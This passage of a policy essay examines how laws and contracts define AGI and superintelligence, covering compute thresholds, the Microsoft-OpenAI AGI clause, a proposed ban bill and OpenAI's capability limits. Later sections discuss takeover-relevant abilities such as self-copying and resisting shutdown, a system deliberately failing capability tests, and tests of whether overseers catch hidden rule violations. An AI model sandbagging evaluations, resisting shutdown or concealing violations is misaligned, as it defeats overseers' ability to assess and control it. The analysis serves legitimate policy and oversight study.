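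The defence of thresholds as a first filter fits some laws better than others. A filter can include harmless models if the first duty is light, and it can miss a few dangerous ones if officials have another way to reach them. In the EU, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. The first duty there is only to notify, but heavier duties follow unless the developer proves that its model should be exempt. California asks mainly for disclosure, so including a harmless model imposes relatively little burden. But California's threshold is more than a first filter, because there is no second stage for models below it. A dangerous model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations would escape SB 53's duties for frontier models entirely.

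Any fixed threshold also becomes outdated. As training becomes more efficient, developers need fewer operations to produce a given dangerous ability, so lawmakers who want to cover that ability have to lower the threshold. But cheaper chips also let more companies afford 10²⁶ operations, and lawmakers have to raise the threshold if they want to cover only the leading developers. American officials who controlled exports of powerful computers in the 1990s mostly had the second problem and kept raising their threshold.

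The AI Act requires the Commission to amend its compute threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", citing better algorithms and more efficient hardware, but does not specify whether to raise or lower it. If the Commission raised it to 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the Act would no longer presume that a model like Llama 3.1 405B presents systemic risk. That seems reasonable for a model that newer ones have long surpassed. But the Act would also no longer presume systemic risk for a new model trained with the same compute, which could be far more capable. The Commission would have to find and designate that model itself.

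## Contracts and laws that turn on AGI or superintelligence

Most AI laws in force count operations or list uses, so they don't have to define intelligence. A few contracts, bills and orders instead attach consequences to the words "AGI" or "superintelligence". Somebody has to decide what the word covers before anyone can know who must pay, who must stop work or who has committed a crime.

### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

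Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019. Under the terms that followed, OpenAI's board decided when the company had reached AGI. In the public description of its structure, OpenAI used its charter's definition of AGI, which refers to outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. It said that Microsoft's licence and the companies' other commercial terms excluded AGI.

A contract can work with a vague key term if it names someone whose decision on the term is binding. OpenAI's board had a conflict of interest in that role, because it would have decided whether its own company still had to share its technology. The charter also gave the board wide discretion, since "most" work could be measured by jobs or by pay.

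In December 2024 The Information reported that the companies had agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would reach AGI when it had systems capable of generating the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Profit is much easier to measure than generality, but it depends on prices, costs and competitors as well as on what a system can do. For example, a system that could bring in $150 billion at a cost of $60 billion would make a profit of $90 billion, so it would not count as AGI. If cheaper electricity then cut the cost to $50 billion, the same system would count as AGI. The reported test also referred to profits that the systems *could* generate, so the companies might have needed an agreed forecast as well as accounts.

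The profit test shows how far a contractual definition can depart from ordinary usage. Few people would call a narrow advertising system generally intelligent because it could earn $100 billion. Two companies can still use such a definition if it divides the money as they intend, just as they can agree that "delivery" happens when a lorry leaves the warehouse. The definition becomes a problem when people outside the contract rely on the result. A minister who heard that OpenAI had achieved AGI under its contract would learn something about the company's finances, but perhaps very little about the technology.

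In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement to require an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI would continue to share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research would last until then or until 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would run to 2032 and include models built after AGI, so less now depended on whether AGI had been reached.

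A panel keeps a company from judging its own case, but it does not supply a definition. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Joscha Bach disagree about whether AGI has arrived, and both have the expertise to sit on such a panel. Without an agreed test, whoever chose the members could largely determine the verdict, even if every member was honest and examined the same evidence. Written criteria would reduce this problem, but the panel would then be applying a definition someone else chose.

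The terms of April 2026 no longer tied payments to technological milestones. In September, Greg Brockman suggested that AGI had arrived, though his remark was not a formal declaration by OpenAI. Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration would have required the panel to rule on whether GPT-6 Astra was AGI, and the revenue share and access to research would have depended on the result. Under the new terms, a disagreement about Astra would not affect what either company owed the other.

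A contract could use a date in place of a term like "AGI", but a law that bans building a certain kind of machine has to describe the machine, even if the ban lasts only until 2032.

### A ban on systems that match people

Senator Bernie Sanders announced a proposal to permanently ban superintelligence on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released Astra, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He and Representative Greg Casar published the proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, later that month. It is S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House.

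*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the two sponsors' summary of their bill, describes what the bill would ban. The first part of the definition covers AI whose capabilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks", as well as any system that someone could easily modify to reach that standard. Roll Call instead describes a system that "exceeds human cognition across domains", and MeriTalk, a technology news site, describes systems that surpass human intelligence.

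A system that only matches people is AGI in the usual sense and falls well short of Bostrom's superintelligence, so the sponsors' wording would ban AGI under the name of superintelligence. That may be a defensible policy, since a machine that matches people might soon help to build one that exceeds them. But a voter who supports a ban on vastly superhuman machines has not necessarily agreed to a ban on machines that only match people.

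"Match or exceed" also needs a comparison group. GPT-6 Astra shows how much the verdict depends on the choice:

| Wording applied to GPT-6 Astra | Compared with an ordinary adult | Compared with leading specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks | Probably covered | Arguable |
| Exceeds people in most fields | Arguable | Probably not covered |

The case that Astra is probably covered is fairly strong. Astra did better than most adults could at very hard mathematics, unfamiliar games and hacking, which a prosecutor could reasonably call a broad range. OpenAI's lawyers could answer that these are only three fields among many and point to Astra's low score on AutomationBench. That score would help them only if they also showed that ordinary people do better on the same tasks.

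The result is less clear when Astra is compared with leading specialists. It may match them in parts of mathematics and hacking, but Ben Goertzel was unimpressed when he used it, which suggests that it would not meet a definition that requires surpassing the best people in nearly every field. One user's experience is weak evidence about most fields, though.

Older and narrower systems are easier to classify than GPT-5. AlphaFold does only one task, however well, so neither wording covers it. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full or nearly full marks for three of their ten abilities. Someone who considers three abilities a broad range could call it a superintelligence under the sponsors' wording, even though its total score was only a little over halfway to AGI.

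Two smaller phrases in the summary extend its reach. The range may consist of domains *or tasks*, so a system that matched people at a hundred legal tasks might qualify even if it could do nothing else. The reference to easy modification could cover a model whose poor scores come from the software around it, as Astra's lower score on ARC-AGI-3 did, because changing that software is much easier than training a model. Including such changes is sensible, since a developer could otherwise stay within the law by releasing a model with a useful setting switched off. But drafters would have to say how much money, skill and time an "easy" modification may take.

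A court would apply the text that Congress enacted, not a summary or a news report, so the exact wording would matter a great deal. The new federal agency would supervise the destruction of superintelligent systems. One reading of the law might require OpenAI to destroy a product that customers already use, while another would forbid only a machine that nobody has built yet.

### Penalties and notice

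People who violated the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty". The sponsors compare the prison term with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

Severe penalties make the missing details more serious, and a developer could challenge the phrase "a broad range" on the same grounds used against Cincinnati's ordinance on annoying gatherings. A requirement that the developer *knew* the system was superintelligent might help by protecting a company that was surprised by what its model could do, but it would not help a company that knew every test result and had to guess which results made a range broad.

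The comparison with nuclear weapons also has a weakness. Someone who builds a bomb normally knows what it is supposed to do, and the design shows it, but developers discover many of a large model's abilities by testing it after training. A ban on *developing* a superintelligent system could therefore apply before anyone could run the tests that would show it was superintelligent.

The bill partly deals with this through a licensing scheme. According to Roll Call, companies would have to submit plans to a new Department of Artificial Intelligence before development and get its final approval before public release. Development of advanced AI would pause until the department had issued safety rules. An official could then tell a company whether its plan was acceptable, which would give much better notice than a statutory phrase, but the official would have to forecast the abilities of a model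 that had not been built.

The bill also includes a threshold of 10²⁵ training operations, the same figure as the EU's. This suits that stage better because developers can calculate the total in advance. Its usefulness depends on how a law connects it to the definition of superintelligence. If a system had to pass the threshold *and* match people, small developers would know they were safe from prosecution. If passing the threshold were enough to stop a project, the law would cover a new copy of Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model that hardly anyone would call superintelligent.

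An earlier Senate bill, S. 2938, combines the two kinds of test differently. According to Congress Docket, a site that summarises bills, S. 2938 defines an "advanced artificial intelligence system" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Secretary of Energy could propose another definition by rule, but Congress would have to approve it. This gives elected politicians control over the definition but makes it slow to correct. The bill's separate definition of "artificial superintelligence" refers to long-term autonomous operation as well as superhuman cognitive performance. Including autonomy would help exclude a chatbot that answers difficult questions but cannot pursue a project for long.

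### Whether anyone could test for the power to disempower humanity

The second part of the sponsors' definition covers AI with enough ability to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing or undermining the American government. This test, which does not compare a system with people, is closer to what worries the sponsors. Sanders told reporters that it would be irresponsible to let companies make their products more advanced if their leaders acknowledged that they were losing control. A system could be mediocre at law and literature and still be covered, so this part avoids the main gap in Bostrom's definition.

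Nobody can test this ability directly. A laboratory can let a model attack a copy of a browser, but it can't run a trial takeover of a civilisation. Waiting to see whether the system succeeds would defeat the purpose of the law. Testers would have to run simulations and test parts of the task, as they do for novel biological weapons.

Even a perfect simulation would need very many trials to rule out a small chance of success. If a model makes 300 independent attempts and fails every time, testers can be 95% confident that its true success rate is below about 1%, because a model with a 1% rate would fail 300 times in a row only about 5% of the time. A 1% rate would be far too high for a disaster of this size. If 100 copies each made one independent attempt, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The real chance could be lower, because attempts would not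 be independent if governments responded to the first one, or higher, because the simulation might leave out a weakness that a real system could exploit.

The result would also depend on what the model can access. A model on an isolated computer cannot carry out any plan outside that computer, but it might do great damage if an army connected it to military communications. Anthropic's sabotage threshold depends partly on the access and trust that people have given a model. If a statute referred only to a system's "capabilities", a court would have to decide whether to assess the system as its owner uses it, as a thief might use it, or with every connection anyone could give it.

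"Undermining" the government is also hard to interpret. A foreign influence campaign that makes voters distrust an election could undermine a government without coming close to overthrowing it, let alone disempowering humanity. The summary presents undermining the government as one way of disempowering humanity, so a judge might require both. Another judge might treat undermining alone as sufficient, and the ban would then cover many systems that can write persuasive propaganda.

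Testers can do better by looking for abilities that a takeover would require. They could test whether a system can copy itself to other computers, keep working after someone tries to shut it down, and raise money without its operators noticing. If a system clearly lacked a required ability, testers would have some reason to conclude that it could not take over. That conclusion would depend on the quality of the tests, and a system such as Astra might fail them deliberately. A system might also find a route to power that did not require the missing ability.

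The bill contains roughly this kind of list. Roll Call reports that it would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. These are easier to test for than the disempowerment of humanity, and testing for them doesn't require a definition of intelligence. But the list would probably cover systems that already exist. Claude Opus 5.5 has already reached Anthropic's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, and even much weaker chatbots can lie convincingly. A program that adjusts its own settings as it learns could be said to modify its functions, so the list might ban ordinary software unless the bill specified which kind of modification it covered.

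The power to disempower humanity therefore seems to work better as a reason for rules than as a test within them. Legislators could use it to choose which abilities the new department should look for, then define each one precisely enough for testers to agree on whether a system has it. The summary already tasks the department with supervising the removal of abilities such as subverting shutdown commands and carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks like the one on Hugging Face.

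Sanders and Casar plan to reintroduce their bill in January 2027, since unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends. Democrats will then hold majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). President Trump could still veto legislation. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring lists superintelligence bans among proposals with emerging bipartisan support, but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

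Another proposal in Congress shows that legislators could address part of the same danger without using the word. According to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise, Representative Lori Trahan has been reworking the FRONTIER Act to require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Officials would still have to define "little", but they could ask for records of who wrote the code, chose the experiments and approved the results. A company wrongly covered by the rule would face an unnecessary audit, which is less harmful than a mistaken ban that could put it out of business.

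### An order that renamed AI

On 29 September 2026, six days after Sanders and Casar published their proposal, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434. It directs federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in their letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. Trump had said a few days earlier that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake".

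The new name does not yet change what any law covers. The order's full text, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives "Super Intelligence" the existing statutory meaning of artificial intelligence, which includes software that only makes predictions. A bank's program that only predicts which customers will repay a loan therefore counts as super intelligence in an agency's report. Arnold & Porter concludes that the order imposes no obligations on private companies and has no enforcement provision.

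A lawyer who reads the definition will know what an agency means, but someone who sees only the heading of a press release may think the government has announced a machine far more capable than people. Confusion would be more likely if Congress banned "artificial superintelligence", because agencies would be using almost the same words for something forbidden and for ordinary software. The ban's own definition would govern in court, but officials would have to explain the difference every time they gave advice.

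The order may matter more because it gave Trump's science and technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a federal definition of "Super Intelligence" for legislation. That period ended on 28 November. Arnold & Porter note that the order does not require anyone to publish the proposal, and no text is known to have been public by early December, so outsiders cannot tell whether Kratsios delivered it on time.

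The proposal must reflect the capabilities that the order describes in its opening section. The order describes systems that do more than automate "discrete aspects of human intelligence" and that "unlock new forms of creativity". This praise would be very hard to use as a legal test. Two examiners could read the same computer-written poem and disagree about whether its creativity was new, and neither could prove the other wrong.

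Kratsios also had to consider whether the new definition should modify, expand or replace the statutory definition of AI. If he proposed a new label with the old meaning, the laws would cover the same systems as before. Adding systems that generate content would remove some doubt about whether the current definition covers chatbots. A definition limited to the most advanced systems would do more damage if Congress replaced the old one with it everywhere. The bank's loan program might then fall outside laws that rely on the definition, even though it could treat borrowers unfairly without any creativity.

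Only Congress can make such a change. Even if it does not, Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* warns that federal terms may diverge from those in state laws, international standards and companies' compliance programmes. A company might then have to describe the same product as AI to California and as SI to a federal agency. This is a nuisance while the two terms mean the same thing, but it could become a legal risk if their meanings later differ.

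Trump has also said that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what companies tell investors, will make the new term mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) explains that the SEC could issue guidance or question companies about their filings, but would probably need a formal rule to bind them. It would have to weigh the rule's costs and might face a challenge under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. A more basic problem is that the rule could mislead the investors the SEC is supposed to protect. A company that sold simple scheduling software would have to tell investors that its product was super intelligence, and an investor who knew the older meaning could be badly misled.

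On the same day, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies set out voluntary controls in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence for "every company that is training and deploying frontier models". Arnold & Porter describe four layers of control, from monitoring inside the company to oversight by an independent committee of its board. Each company would monitor its models' abilities in areas such as hacking, biology and chemistry. Companies could apply most of these controls without deciding whether a model was superintelligent, though they would need to agree on what "frontier" means.

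The American and Chinese governments have likewise used different names for the same talks. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Diplomats can exchange information under two names if both sides know which meetings are meant. But an agreement to ban superintelligence, which the Sanders and Casar bill would direct American officials to seek, would require both governments to agree on what the word covers. If one thought it had promised not to build systems that match people, and the other thought it had promised not to build systems that far surpass them, each could accuse the other of bad faith while keeping its own version of the promise.

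### Limits on how far AI may exceed people

The shared limits that OpenAI proposed on 30 November 2026 would allow superintelligence but restrict how far it may surpass people. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and Brockman call for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system, one that reliably does what people intend, if it were vastly beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. Companies would also have to justify their safeguards at each capability threshold in a series.

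This proposal requires more measurement than the ban does, because the ban only has to separate forbidden systems from permitted ones. Limiting how far a system may exceed people requires placing people and machines on one scale with meaningful distances. Neither levels nor percentiles can provide those distances.

OpenAI calls perplexity, the measure of text prediction on which it would partly base the limits, its "closest approximation of model IQ". Testers calculate it as follows:

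> perplexity = 2^(average number of bits per token)

A token to which the model gave probability *p* takes log₂(1/*p*) bits to encode, so a likely token takes fewer bits than an unlikely one. If a model gives the three tokens in a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, they take 1, 2 and 3 bits. The average is 2 bits, so the perplexity is 2² = 4.

The figure depends on how a developer divides text into tokens. Suppose two models each need 4,000 bits to predict the same passage. The first developer divides the passage into 1,000 tokens, for an average of 4 bits per token and a perplexity of 16. The second divides it into 2,000 smaller tokens, for an average of 2 bits per token and a perplexity of 4. The second model looks much better, although the two predicted the passage equally well. Testers can solve this problem by counting bits per character. They would also have to use the same text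 for every model and keep it secret, because a model that had seen the text in training could predict it easily.

OpenAI published its perplexity figures over time to help establish a shared measure. InfoCom reports that the figures come from the company's internal code and that outsiders cannot verify them. An independent tester with access to several companies' models could run them all on the same secret text. This would show which model predicted the text best, but not which was the most dangerous.

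Perplexity is especially unsuitable for a limit defined relative to people. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues found in 2022 that people were consistently worse at predicting the next token than even fairly small language models. If the limit were human performance on this measure, models that could not do most office jobs would have passed it years ago. A regulator could use perplexity to compare one model with another, but would need a separate way to decide what perplexity counts as "too far beyond people", and OpenAI has not supplied one. IQ, to which OpenAI compares perplexity, is at least based on how people perform.

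The standard is even harder to set because human capabilities grow. The abilities of people without tools change slowly, but if "people" includes those who use AI, each new model may make its users more capable and so raise the limit for the next model. Such a limit might restrict very little. A law would have to specify which tools the people in the comparison may use, and perhaps from what year, as companies do when they measure how much help a model gives a novice.

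OpenAI's plan for the first threshold is more practical. It would focus on monitorability, meaning whether people can reliably tell what a model is doing. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) links the plan to an essay of 22 November in which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called on developers to agree on how monitoring would need to improve before they cross each threshold.

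Testers could measure part of this without defining intelligence. They might train or instruct a model to break a rule secretly in 200 tasks, mix those tasks with harmless ones, and ask its overseers to find the violations. If the overseers missed 10 violations (5%) with one model but 50 (25%) with the next, a law or contract could stop the company until it had improved its monitoring. This test measures how well people can detect what a system tries to conceal, which is much closer to the concern about control than a score for predicting text. However, violations the testers arrange may be easier to spot than those a model would choose itself.

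OpenAI's first principle applies even to a system that never breaks a rule, so monitoring would not cover everything in it. Testers would also have to find out whether people understand the system's work. They could take 100 of its designs, put a serious flaw in half, and ask engineers which are safe to build. If the engineers judged only about 50 correctly, they would be doing no better than chance. Without measuring the system's intelligence, the company could then have good evidence that the people responsible for approving its work could not understand it, at least in that field.

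OpenAI accepts that applying shared standards "will inevitably require some degree of judgment". According to InfoCom, it leaves open who would judge, how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments would play. Altman called the proposal a high-level idea whose details "will matter a lot", in a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). He and Brockman want society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Until someone specifies who decides for society, each developer would have to interpret the limits for itself, much as OpenAI's board once had to interpret AGI.
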